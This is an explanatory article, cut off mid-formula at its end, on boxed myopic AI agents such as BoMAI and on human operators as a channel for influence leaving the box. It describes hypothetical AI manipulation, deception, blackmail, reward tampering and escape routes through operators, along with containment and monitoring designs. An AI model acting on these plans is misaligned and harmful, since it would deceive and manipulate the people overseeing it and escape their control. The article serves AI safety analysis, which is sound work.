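# Human operators as a channel out of a boxed AI whose reward ends with each episode

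## Boxed AI, episodes and human operators

A boxed AI is an artificial intelligence system that its developers run behind physical barriers and software restrictions meant to stop information from leaving except by a route they have approved. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm. The box is meant to let people use an AI before they know how far to trust it. In most versions, the approved route ends at a person who reads the AI's answers on a screen and later acts on some of them.

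A human operator makes a boxed AI's isolation incomplete. Walls can block radio signals and a computer can be kept off the network, but an operator who reads the AI's answers will remember them after leaving. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed a design meant to be safe despite this. The AI sits in a sealed room and receives reward only for the current session, which ends when the human leaves. They argue that the AI then has nothing to gain from events outside the room. Its answers may still have effects there, and the same human may come back. How much such an AI could influence the world or its own later sessions through its operators depends partly on its incentives and partly on how easily those people are persuaded and what they do next.

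### A researcher in a sealed room

Suppose a cancer researcher enters a room with one computer, which runs an AI. The door closes behind her, and no information can leave while it stays closed. She types in her laboratory's data and asks the AI for a research plan. The AI prints one, she objects to parts of it, and the AI revises it. After each exchange she rates the answer from 0 to 1. Two hours later she opens the door, walks out and starts testing the plan.

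The AI in this example is an agent, a system that chooses actions to obtain reward. Its actions are pieces of text. Reward is the number that the agent's designers build or train it to maximize, and here it comes from the researcher's scores. Her two hours make up one episode, a bounded stretch of interaction whose rewards are fixed once it ends. The sealed room and the software restrictions form the box. The researcher is the operator, which here means anyone who converses with the AI or rates it and goes on living after the episode. (AI companies often use the same word for a business that deploys a model.) Everything beyond the box is the outside world, which includes the researcher once she leaves.

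A myopic agent chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. If episode *i* has *m* steps, and r(i, j) is the reward at step *j*, the agent maximises the expected value of

r(i, 1) + r(i, 2) + … + r(i, m)

and no term from episode *i* + 1 appears in the sum. The restriction applies to reward. It does not apply to memory or intelligence: Cohen and colleagues allow their agent to use the whole record of earlier episodes when it picks an action. Such an agent could know what the researcher asked last month and predict that she will return next month. It simply earns nothing now for whatever happens then.

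An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps obtain reward, not for its own sake. Within the two hours, finding out which statistical methods the researcher trusts could be an instrumental goal, since a plan that uses them will probably score better. An agent rewarded over years might have much larger instrumental goals, such as persuading her to connect it to a network or getting control of the machine that records its scores. The myopic design is meant to make these larger goals useless to the agent.

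Simple tasks don't require a human in the room, because a program can hand out the reward. But Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to write a program that scores a good argument or a promising research agenda, so a person has to judge. They state that the human is there only to widen the range of tasks the AI can take on, not as a safety measure. Awkwardly, open-ended research requires an operator, and it is also a large part of what would make a boxed AI worth building.

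### From confined programs to oracles

Computer scientists worried about leaks from isolated programs long before anyone could build an AI that needed boxing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening files it has no right to see, but it is harder to stop it from sending the program's owner the data it legitimately received. Lampson named this the confinement problem and noted that the customer usually sees no sign of a leak.

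Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places that the service can write to and another program can read, such as a temporary file. Covert channels are features of the system that nobody intended for communication. For example, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program running at the same time can decode a message from the slowdowns. Legitimate channels exist for a good reason but carry more information than they should. Lampson's example was the bill. The owner of the service has to receive a copy, so the service can encode private data in the amount. He wrote that restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures.

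Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, unable to keep information from one call to the next. Total isolation would then guarantee confinement, but he judged it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He therefore proposed weaker rules. Under "transitivity", any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. Under "masking", the caller decides in advance everything that the confined program may put into its legitimate and covert channels. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested an easier alternative, limiting how much information a covert channel could carry.

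All of this assumes that information can safely reach the caller. Lampson defined confinement as preventing a program from transmitting information to any program *except* its caller, since the caller is the customer whose data needs protecting. In the boxed-AI case the operator is the caller, and the danger lies in what she learns from the AI, which Lampson's definition exempts. His techniques can block paths that bypass her, such as cables, power consumption or shared disks, but not the path through her. Extending his rules to her gives strange results. Transitivity would require confining her along with the machine, and masking would require her to settle the text of the answer beforehand, which would leave her no reason to ask.

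An AI that acts in the world only by answering questions has far fewer ways to do damage than one that controls robots, bank accounts or servers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, called such a system an Oracle AI. They found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges, and they examined various methods of control and the weaknesses of each. A good deal of the difficulty arises because an answer is itself an action. A sufficiently capable oracle might deceive or bribe its questioner, or give advice whose consequences lead, several steps later, to its own release.

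Better engineering cannot remove this problem completely, even if the AI is neither hostile nor especially clever. Suppose the AI can give several possible answers to the researcher's question. If she would do exactly the same things after leaving the room whichever answer she received, the AI has told her nothing she can use. If she would act differently after even two of the answers, the AI's choice between them affects the outside world. A useful box is therefore always partly open. Developers can narrow the opening, for instance by allowing only short answers, but no improvement to the box can close it completely while somebody still uses the answers.

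The term "operator channel" covers every way an AI's outputs can affect the outside world or later episodes through what an operator remembers, believes, carries or does. An AI that breaks out through a software flaw is using a different channel, and repairing that flaw does not affect the operator channel.

### The causal chain

The first link in the operator channel runs from the text on the screen to the researcher's mind. She reads that two existing drugs should work together against a tumour that resists each of them separately, and she comes to believe it, or half believe it. Her belief has two effects. While she is still in the room, it leads her to enter a high score, which is the effect that counts toward the agent's reward. After the door opens and she leaves, it leads her to order the drugs, drop another experiment to make room for this one, and mention to a colleague that the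 machine is good on drug resistance.

Three months later the colleague takes a turn in the room. He brings results from the first plan and a favourable opinion of the AI, and he asks a question he would not otherwise have thought of. The starting conditions of the second episode therefore depend partly on text the AI printed in the first. The researcher could also have come back herself, which would make the link more direct.

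Cohen and colleagues represent the same structure as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can influence what. The state of the room in one episode influences the outside world, which influences the state of the room in the next. The room and the outside world can influence each other only between episodes, when an operator can leave and return. The agent's actions during an episode therefore cannot affect that episode's rewards by way of the outside world.

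Ending the reward when the operator leaves thus removes the agent's stake in the later links but leaves the links intact. The agent is roughly like a consultant who is paid in full before the client acts on the advice. The consultant has no financial interest in what follows, but the client may still restructure the whole company because of the advice. The comparison is imperfect because a human consultant, unlike a strictly myopic agent, has a reputation to protect.

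Lasting influence through operators could arise in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do little about another. First, the agent might pursue influence as an instrumental goal, which requires that it can expect some reward from that influence. Second, training might favour influence even if no agent plans for it. This could happen if developers repeatedly keep the versions of a system that earn more reward over many episodes, and those versions happen to leave operators more generous. Third, influence may be a by-product of a plan that scores highest within one episode. Such a plan may also leave the operator overconfident for a year, although the agent gains nothing from her overconfidence after she leaves.

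### Operators in present practice

People in a similar position to the researcher appear at several points in AI companies' work, although the companies do not keep their models in sealed rooms with one visitor at a time. Companies pay raters to compare or score a model's answers during training. Raters resemble the researcher in one important way, because their judgements feed into the reward and they come back for another shift, but they seldom act on what they have read. Users do act on it, and companies can also collect their ratings and use them in later training. Laboratory staff may combine these roles by testing a model, relying on it for their own work, and then helping to decide how to train the next one. Whatever they have absorbed from the model can therefore influence the next one's training unusually directly.

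Recent measures at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, show how isolation and human use fit together in practice. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that in October 2026, after a series of incidents, the company stopped letting its frontier (most advanced) models reach the internet during training. The models use a stored version of the web instead, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Lampson had suggested something similar on a small scale. When someone wants to change a file that a confined program is reading, the system can give the program a private copy, so that the person changing the file gets no signal that it was being read.

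OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described the research stage in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI holds that alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, cannot yet prevent harm by itself at this stage, so the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It uses three layers: sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

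OpenAI does not present isolation as sufficient. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors most internal and external uses of its models. These precautions concern what a model does through computers. They do not stop people from reading its output, since that would defeat the purpose of building it. Even in the research stage, staff use models inside the isolated environment. However, much of training runs without a person looking at each step, which 日本時事新聞 lists among OpenAI's reasons for strict controls there. Many training episodes therefore have no operator in the sense used here.

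Before public release, employees begin to use the model for real work outside the isolated environment, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT, and the company uses what it learns to decide whether to release the model. According to 日本時事新聞, a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls the move to internal use a major change in risk, and first requires tests of the model's alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. The box around training is therefore real but temporary, and the people who decide when to open it have been working with the model.

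An AI system can also carry information from one conversation to the next. A language model's parameters do not normally change while it talks with a user, so without additional software it retains nothing from earlier conversations. Many assistants now have that software, and ChatGPT has offered a form of it since 2024. The program saves notes from one conversation, or searches the transcripts of earlier ones, and gives the model the relevant text when a new conversation begins. Memory was the first item on Lampson's list of leaks, because a service that remembers can collect data and hand it over when its owner later calls it. In the same way, an assistant's output today can affect its behaviour next month through a saved file, whether or not the user remembers the exchange. Developers can inspect or erase that file, but they cannot do the same with the user's memory, and a user who has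 saved a transcript can undo the erasure by pasting it into a new conversation.

Stored memory also makes it harder to say where an episode ends. A user might hold a series of connected conversations about one project over several weeks and rate the assistant only when the project is finished. If training credits that rating to the whole series, the episode lasts for weeks, and the user leaves and returns many times during it.

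## Why a boxed, myopic agent should have no use for the outside world

In the design that Cohen and colleagues proposed, a door determines when an episode ends, so nobody has to judge it. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a mathematical construction meant for proving results about its behavior. Nobody could run it as written, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, an impractical search method that came before game-playing programs such as AlphaZero.

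An agent rewarded over years could gain by controlling the machine that records its rewards and then getting rid of anyone who might interfere. AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, would do this if it found a way. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power, because power makes most goals easier to reach. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception.

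### The room, the door and the mentor

At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator types a reply, also of limited length, and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If she presses the button to open the door while steps remain, the door opens only after the computer completes the episode by recording a reward of zero and an empty reply for each remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if she never presses the button. BoMAI then does nothing until an operator starts the next episode, when the door locks again. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs an operating system with a mathematical proof that it works as specified.

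The zeros mean that BoMAI loses reward when the operator leaves early. If she walks out after 25 steps of a 40-step episode, the last 15 earn nothing. In the online discussion of an early draft, which Cohen (2019) opened with *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that this could reward a false answer. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If she does, telling her so would make her leave, so BoMAI earns more by answering no. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving.

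To choose its text, BoMAI needs a world-model, a learned account of how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It starts with an enormous set of candidate models and gives each a prior weight, its credibility before any evidence. After each exchange it adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, so that models which predicted the exchange well gain on those which did not. At the start of an episode it takes the model with the highest weight and plans with that one alone. From step *j* of episode *i* onwards, the myopic agent's sum of rewards becomes

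V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j + 1) + … + r(i, m) | everything recorded so far ]

where E is the expected value according to the chosen model.

In some episodes BoMAI does not choose the text at all. A human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses it instead, so that BoMAI can learn from what happens. The probability of handing over an episode is

p = min{ 1, η × expected information gain }

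where η is a constant and the information concerns both the world and the mentor's own habits. Cohen's reason for using a person was safety. A sufficiently curious agent exploring by itself, he wrote in the 2019 discussion, would have to try killing everyone just to check that this wasn't some strange cheat code. In the draft the mentor sits in a sealed room of her own, can read the record of earlier exchanges, and may leave only when the operator does. She too therefore reads BoMAI's output and then goes home, which makes her part of the operator channel.

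BoMAI hands control to the mentor less and less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of the squared handover probabilities over all episodes is finite, which means, roughly, that the probability in episode i falls faster than 1/√i. They also proved that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's. Both results assume that BoMAI's candidate models of the world and of the mentor's behaviour each include the true one. The results concern only rewards, so an answer that convinces the operator counts the same as a correct one.

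### Four premises

The safety argument has four premises:

1. BoMAI chooses its text only to raise the reward of the current episode.
2. Nothing it prints can affect the outside world before the door opens.
3. Once the door opens, the rewards of that episode can no longer change.
4. BoMAI's world-model represents all of this correctly.

If they all hold, no outside event caused by what BoMAI prints can affect a reward that BoMAI is trying to obtain. After her visit, the researcher may order the two drugs, found a company or burn down her laboratory, but the scores from that visit will not change. BoMAI therefore has no reason to aim for any of these outcomes or to avoid them.

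By definition, BoMAI pursues only the current episode's reward, because it exactly maximises a sum that contains no later terms. If developers trained a system instead of specifying it line by line, they would have to find out whether it also pursued only current reward. The claim that nothing leaves the box before the episode ends depends on walls and physics.

The claim about the world-model is the hardest to establish, because BoMAI starts out ignorant and has to learn how its room operates. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer journal version of the work, distinguishes two conditions: interfering with the outside world must be useless for obtaining reward, which a properly built room ensures, and the agent must believe this, since it plans according to its model. An agent that wrongly expected a passer-by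 to break in and type perfect scores would try to get a message to that passer-by, however good the walls were. Cohen and colleagues draw a general lesson for safety research, that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself guarantee safe behaviour.

### When memory counts as reward

One objection to the claim that rewards can no longer change is that the scores are stored in a computer's memory, where somebody could alter them later. As Cohen and colleagues put it, they are "set in silicon, a famously mutable substrate".

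The 2019 draft compares two world-models to show why this matters. One simulates events until the operator enters her score, and outputs that score. The other keeps simulating for a further year, and outputs whatever number the computer's memory then holds for that step. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models make identical predictions. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(record | memory model) / P(record | entry model)

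and the final fraction equals 1. Ten thousand honest episodes would leave the odds exactly where they started.

The two models nevertheless lead to very different plans. If reward is what the researcher types, nothing that happens after she leaves can affect it. But if reward is what the memory holds a year later, BoMAI's best plan may be to persuade her to start some process, once she is outside, that ends with a person or program overwriting the stored scores with ones. Securing that result against interference could require a great deal of power, and the draft describes a plan in which BoMAI causes a new agent to be created in the outside world to acquire that power. BoMAI would still be myopic, since it would be maximising only this episode's reward, but it would have a mistaken idea of what that reward is.

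Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2019 discussion that experience would correct the mistake, so a theorem about the long run needed no special defence against such models. Whenever the agent acted on a plan to corrupt its memory, the two models would have to make different predictions about what happened next, and the wrong one would lose weight. This could happen only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that did not depend on the agent behaving dangerously in the meantime.

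Cohen had good reason to want this, since a failed attempt to take power is a damaging way to learn. Christiano's reasoning also assumes that the attempts fail. If someone succeeded in overwriting the scores, the altered record would match the memory model's prediction and strengthen it. The journal version explicitly assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Christiano doubted that Cohen had achieved the stronger aim. He thought other things resembling memory could cause the same trouble, and that the theorem excluded them only by the same appeal to the long run.

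### A prior that penalises memory use

The evidence cannot distinguish the two models, so their prior weights must. In their 2019 draft, Cohen and colleagues proposed penalising slow models and giving some departing operators a drug that causes amnesia. They dropped both measures from the version they presented in 2020 at AAAI, a major AI conference, and instead penalised the use of memory during an episode.

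In the journal version, every candidate world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each machine has two working tapes, one with a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and one of unlimited length. During an episode the machine reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape freely but cannot output anything. The prior weight of a machine with *S* internal states is proportional to

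β^Space / (S² × N), where Space = ℓ + log₂ S

Here *N* is the number of machines with *S* states, and β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β penalizes memory more harshly.

During the researcher's visit, the entry model has to track the room for two hours, including the researcher and what she is thinking. It can treat the city outside as frozen and update it after she leaves, when the unlimited tape becomes available. But the memory model has to output a reward at every step, and that reward depends on a year of later events in the outside world, so it has to compute that year during the episode, on the short tape.

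Each extra cell multiplies a model's prior weight by β. If β is one half and the memory model needs 100 extra cells, its weight falls by a factor of more than 10³⁰. These figures are illustrative, and the real ones would be far larger.

The penalty also slows learning, because it applies to large accurate models as well as large dangerous ones. Suppose an accurate model needs 100 more cells than a crude one. BoMAI then needs about 100 bits of evidence to overcome the difference in prior weight if β is one half, and about 2,000 bits if β is one in a million. A designer who wants more safety therefore has to accept that the agent will use a cruder model of the world for longer.

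### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues want BoMAI to end up with a world-model they call benign, meaning that the rewards it predicts match some real feature of the world that does not depend on outside events affected by the current episode's actions. A model that predicts the score the researcher types is benign, unlike one that predicts the number the memory holds next year. In the journal version, they note that a model which fails the test may track a feature that depends on the outside world, or may track nothing recognisable.

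A model is "ε-accurate on-policy after *i*" if, given everything recorded before episode *i*, its probabilities for all later events differ from the true ones by at most ε. "On-policy" restricts this to events that follow from the way the agent actually behaves, so the model can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

Let μ be a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. The Space Requirements Assumption is then as follows:

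If ε is sufficiently small, then with probability 1, for all *i*, any non-benign model that is ε-accurate on-policy after *i* uses more space than μ.

From this they derive the Eventual Benignity theorem. Writing ν̂(i) for the model with which BoMAI plans in episode *i*, it is

lim (β → 0) P[ there is an i₀ such that ν̂(i) is benign for every i > i₀ ] = 1

where the probability is for the true environment and BoMAI's own behaviour.

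The proof relies on a result Hutter published in 2009, which implies that, with probability 1, the model BoMAI plans with eventually becomes ε-accurate and stays so. As β approaches zero, the probability that this model also eventually uses no more space than μ approaches 1. By the assumption, an accurate model that was not benign would use more space than μ, so a model that meets both conditions must be benign.

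The result holds only in the limit, in two respects. First, it guarantees that every model is benign after some episode i₀, but it does not bound how late that episode comes, and an observer could not tell that it had passed. The theorem therefore offers no assurance about early visitors, even the first hundred. Second, the probability reaches 1 only as the memory penalty becomes infinitely harsh, so it may fall short of 1 for any β that a designer could choose. Cohen and colleagues accordingly describe BoMAI as "probably asymptotically unambitious".

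For this early period, they argue informally that BoMAI will soon notice that opening the door early brings no further reward, which the mentor can demonstrate repeatedly. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this well before it knows enough to form elaborate plans there. They concede that some readers will find this hand-waving. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the memory model also predicts zeros after an early exit, provided nobody edits them later. Most of the protection would come from the agent's ignorance of the outside world, which shrinks each time a well-informed visitor types in data.

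The Space Requirements Assumption is plausible for the models that motivated it, because simulating the room and a year of the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone. But the assumption covers every accurate model that fails the test for being benign, including models that track nothing recognisable, and the memory comparison gives no particular reason to expect those to be large.

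The room and the outside world are also harder to separate than the two tapes suggest, because a good model of the researcher has to include her expectations about tomorrow, and so already contains a rough model of the outside world. David Krueger won one of Cohen's prizes in 2019 for a related worry, that a model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. His comment predates the memory penalty. The assumption still holds if fully simulating the following year takes more memory than the rough model does, which seems likely, though nobody has proved it.

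Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for learning agents. For each of ten tasks, they took the above-median entry with the smallest neural network, measured by the width of its widest hidden layer, and compared that width with the number of variables describing the task. The width was 20 for a task with two variables, 64 for one with eight, and 400 and 1,600 for the two tasks with 24.

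The trend is in the right direction but loose, as the fourfold gap between the two largest tasks shows. The networks also only had to score well, which doesn't necessarily require a full model of the task. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that a better test would compare one environment with a second that contains it. A room and the world around it are such a pair, but they found no existing data for this kind of comparison.

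### Threats through the operator

Indifference to the outside world also creates a problem. BoMAI could print a threat that the plan the researcher takes home will cause a disaster unless she enters perfect scores. If she complied, BoMAI would have no incentive to remove the danger, because it gains nothing from her safety after the episode. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than ordinary deception, which they expect operators to discover and correct over repeated visits.

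Their main reply is that BoMAI can carry out a threat only if the operator acts as its agent, knowingly or not, after she leaves the room. She can defeat the threat by doing nothing with what she has read, so it is hardly credible. They add that a global catastrophe is probably not the most believable thing BoMAI could threaten.

This reply works well when the threat is explicit, because the researcher can throw away the printout and go home. It works less well for harm she might cause unknowingly. She can't discard only the dangerous idea if she doesn't recognise the danger, and discarding everything she learned would defeat the purpose of the visit. But BoMAI's indifference also weakens its bargaining position. If it has no reason to protect her after she complies, she gains nothing by complying. It also can't credibly threaten revenge in a later episode, because by then it will be maximising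 another visitor's scores and will punish her only if that happens to help.

Cohen and colleagues do not rule out blackmail, but they point out that even a BoMAI that used it would be seeking only high scores in the room.

### Can anyone trust the room?

The argument assumes that the room stays sealed until the episode ends. A leak would matter most if its effects could return before then. For example, if a message got out and an accomplice broke in within the two hours and typed perfect scores, an event outside would have raised the current reward. If such a route existed, even a perfectly accurate world-model would not be benign, and the Space Requirements Assumption would be false, since μ cannot use more space than itself.

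One participant in the 2019 discussion wondered whether it might be enough for the agent to believe that the box works, even if it doesn't. That could help for a while, but BoMAI's predictions approach the truth about all the consequences of its own behaviour, so a false belief would last only until something BoMAI did revealed the leak.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an elaborate room, which they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where she can see the screen but cannot reach the machine. She types by interrupting laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and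 blows up the structure with her inside. Cohen and colleagues consider this risk much smaller than the occupational risk of a coal miner or an astronaut. To leave, she blocks another beam, which ends the episode, disarms the explosives, lets in air and unlocks the doors.

Most of these layers are meant to contain the operator, because BoMAI might have persuaded her to signal to the outside. The argument that the room can contain her starts from a list of everything that can carry information through space: waves in matter such as sound, packets of matter, light, and gravitational waves. It also assumes that she can't start a nuclear reaction with her body and clothes, and can't control any particles she emits that pass through glass.

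The weakest point is the solid support that holds up the glass box, since she could send vibrations through it. Cohen and colleagues would damp the vibrations and hide the remainder in random noise, relying on the human body's limited energy. They also consider neutrinos, which pass through almost everything. A detector could in principle track her movements by the neutrinos she blocks, but a typical person blocks one every few years. They aim to keep the leak below a chosen number of bits rather than eliminate it, and they do not work out the engineering of the support in detail.

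Sceptics in the 2019 discussion objected that a proof that escape is physically impossible depends on the physics it assumes, and a superintelligent AI might know more physics than the people who built the room. If an unknown channel let the AI move matter directly, the AI would not need a listener. On this view, an AI that would be dangerous with unlimited power is unsafe to build, however it is contained. Cohen answered that relying on a physical impossibility is different from trying to outwit the AI, and that he thought further channels were very unlikely.

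The box and the agent's myopia depend on each other. BoMAI has no use for the outside world partly because the sealed room cuts it off while reward is still available. Without the seal, the same myopic agent might find an accomplice very useful. Some also argued that the box is redundant, because it need not be secure if the AI has no incentive to get out, and the AI need not be safe if it can't get out, but this overlooks how the two parts of the design work together.

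Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that undiscovered physics offers a way through the walls, so adding concrete won't resolve the disagreement. But we can compare the agent's options. Reward is capped at 1 per step. If BoMAI can already get close to that cap by impressing the researcher, a secret channel through the walls would gain it very little, and it would do better to put the effort into impressing her.

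### What "unambitious" means

Cohen originally called BoMAI "benign". Dai won $20 for objecting that such an agent would still manipulate the operator's mind if that earned the maximum reward. Cohen agreed that "there is no guarantee about what happens to the operator", and "unambitious" replaced "benign" in the paper's title, though "benign" remained the technical term for a safe world-model.

In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues use a new word, "unambitious", for an agent to which steering the outside world in one direction or another is not instrumentally useful. Such an agent may still seek influence inside the room, where the operator decides its score.

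By definition, BoMAI has no motive to change the outside world, but it may still have large effects there. If the researcher's two drugs work, an unambitious agent will have saved lives, and if the plan was persuasive but wrong, her laboratory may have lost a year, though the agent had no interest in either outcome. The draft argues that an agent is unlikely to acquire great power by chance when nothing selects for it. This is reasonable, because acquiring power usually takes sustained planning. The argument is much less reassuring about the beliefs an operator takes home, because BoMAI has a reason to shape those beliefs while she is in the room entering scores.

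## Lasting influence as a by-product of winning the operator's approval

By-product influence is a lasting effect on people or the world that an agent did not choose for its own sake and gains nothing from. For example, BoMAI has a strong incentive to change the cancer researcher's mind while she is entering scores, and her mind stays changed after she leaves. This effect is a by-product if the agent would print the same text even knowing that she would forget the whole conversation as she walked out. If it would print something different, the lasting effect was part of its plan. An agent that hoped to have its stored scores overwritten next year would have to change its plan, because it needs her to do something after she leaves. A correctly informed BoMAI would change nothing, since it needs her conviction only until she enters the last score.

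The theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved concerns influence the agent wants, and it puts no limit on by-products.

### Dai's side effect and Cohen's reply

Wei Dai and Michael Cohen argued about harmful by-products in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Cohen had written that he would ask BoMAI how to build a safe AI without BoMAI's limits, and ask in the next episode why its answer would fail. Dai replied that this would be useful if Cohen could get around "mind hacking", meaning roughly any output that wins a high score by bypassing the operator's judgement. Cohen thought the problem was manageable because an operator leaving the room hypnotised would not be a catastrophe, and the developers could change the setup, for instance by having a second person watch the first.

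Dai worried more about persuasion than hypnosis. The AI might convince the operator of a world view on which she ought to be very generous to it, or give her a series of answers that felt extremely insightful and made her want more. Afterwards she might want to spread these ideas, even though the AI had not aimed at that. Dai thought there was a greater than 90% chance that hypnosis or something like this would be BoMAI's best strategy if the episodes and answers were long enough.

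Cohen granted that BoMAI might well face pressure to make operators devoted to it, but he doubted that a catastrophe would follow. He argued that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world or cause an extinction, and that BoMAI has no incentive to teach them how. His general rule was that "with optimization pressure, surprising things happen, but without optimization pressure, surprising things don't". He called this a default to use before looking closely at a particular side effect.

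Dai answered that he was worried about bad but extremely persuasive ideas, not an operator who seizes power. Such ideas could drastically limit what humanity achieves. A good long-run future might require people, or whoever comes after them, to solve certain moral and philosophical problems correctly, and the spread of a wrong answer could prevent that. Cohen suggested checking history for ideas that had won over enough powerful people to do damage on this scale. He did not think even Christianity qualified, either in how readily it spread or in how far it ruled out a satisfactory future.

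Cohen noted that he and Dai both expected a superintelligence to succeed if it set out to spread such an idea. The remaining question was how likely this was to happen by accident, when the AI only "tries to get a human in a closed box to love it". Dai conceded that an AI with no goals outside the box is much less risky than one that has them. Cohen conceded that nobody can rule out side effects, because they are the only reason the machine is useful. He compared the situation to the first nuclear reaction, when people were right to ask whether unprecedented heat would ignite the atmosphere, and said that a general AI might likewise cause unprecedented mental states.

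Dai replied, correctly, that his concern was more specific. He had described a mechanism in which the belief that earns the high score is also the belief the operator wants to share. Cohen awarded him $40 for the comment, listing it as "A plausible dangerous side-effect".

Cohen could have added that an idea that wins over one person in a sealed room won't necessarily spread well outside it. BoMAI can spend two hours adapting every sentence to the researcher and answering her objections as they arise, but her colleagues get only a summary from her, and her powers of persuasion are ordinary. However, she can also recommend that they visit the room themselves, and answers that leave people wanting more would encourage such visits.

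### Repairing one manipulation at a time

Cohen's confidence depended partly on developers being able to try again. Paul Christiano had complained that operators would get answers that look good to a human but might not be good. Cohen replied that if the agent is safe, developers can keep adjusting the setup until, he hoped, the answers that look good are also good. Another participant argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would be an easier way to get a perfect score. Cohen agreed, but he expected manipulation to be hard compared with other tasks, and he said developers could make it harder if it proved easy.

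Dai objected that repeated repair is itself a search. Suppose the AI could manipulate an operator in *n* ways, a few of which would be catastrophic for the world. A developer who abandons the design after seeing one manipulation has sampled only one of the *n*. A developer who blocks each manipulation and reruns the AI until it gives a useful answer may sample many. The second developer is more likely to get a useful answer, but also more likely to encounter a catastrophic manipulation along the way.

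Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 forms of manipulation, one of them catastrophic, and that the AI is equally likely to use them in any order. If the developer abandons the design after the first manipulation, the chance that it was the catastrophic one is 1 in 20, or 5%. If the developer instead has to see and block ten forms before the AI gives an honest answer, the chance that the catastrophic one was among them is 10 in 20, or 50%.

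Cohen said this didn't seem right to him. Manipulation aimed only at a score still didn't seem very dangerous to him, so on his view the list may not include the catastrophic form at all. He invited others to weigh in, and he and Dai left the matter there. The arithmetic supports Dai only if at least one dangerous form exists and the AI would find it by trying to please the operator. It also assumes that each repair blocks a single form. A repair that blocked many forms at once, such as a strict limit on the length of answers, would shorten the search.

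The developer also has to recognise each manipulation to block it, a difficulty Dai's argument leaves out. An unnoticed manipulation looks like the useful answer the developer was waiting for, so the repairs stop. The procedure therefore tends to end with either an honest answer or a well-hidden manipulation.

Cohen had some reason to expect honest answers to win. In a related exchange about two AIs debating in front of the operator, he predicted that she would become noticeably better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, so correct reasoning would be the AI's best way to seem convincing. Dai thought the operator might instead have so many exploitable weaknesses that the AIs would spend the debate exploring them, and he saw no way to find out without testing it with a superintelligent AI.

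### Odds when approval and side effects go together

Cohen's rule about optimisation pressure is sensible for effects that have nothing to do with the score. It is less reliable for effects that tend to accompany a high score, because selecting for one thing also selects for whatever goes with it. Let S be the score that a text would earn and L the size of some lasting effect on the reader. BoMAI looks only at S. Suppose that it chooses among 1,000 texts, that S and L both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The best-scoring of 1,000 texts has an expected S about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so

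expected L of the chosen text = average L + 3.24 × ρ standard deviations.

If ρ is zero, Cohen's rule holds exactly and the lasting effect is no larger than chance would make it. If ρ is 0.3, the lasting effect is about one standard deviation above average, even though the agent's calculation doesn't include it. Searching through a million texts would raise it to about one and a half standard deviations. These figures are illustrative, and real texts may not follow bell curves.

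The correlation also matters over many visits. If a harmful side effect has probability *p* in each episode, and episodes are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

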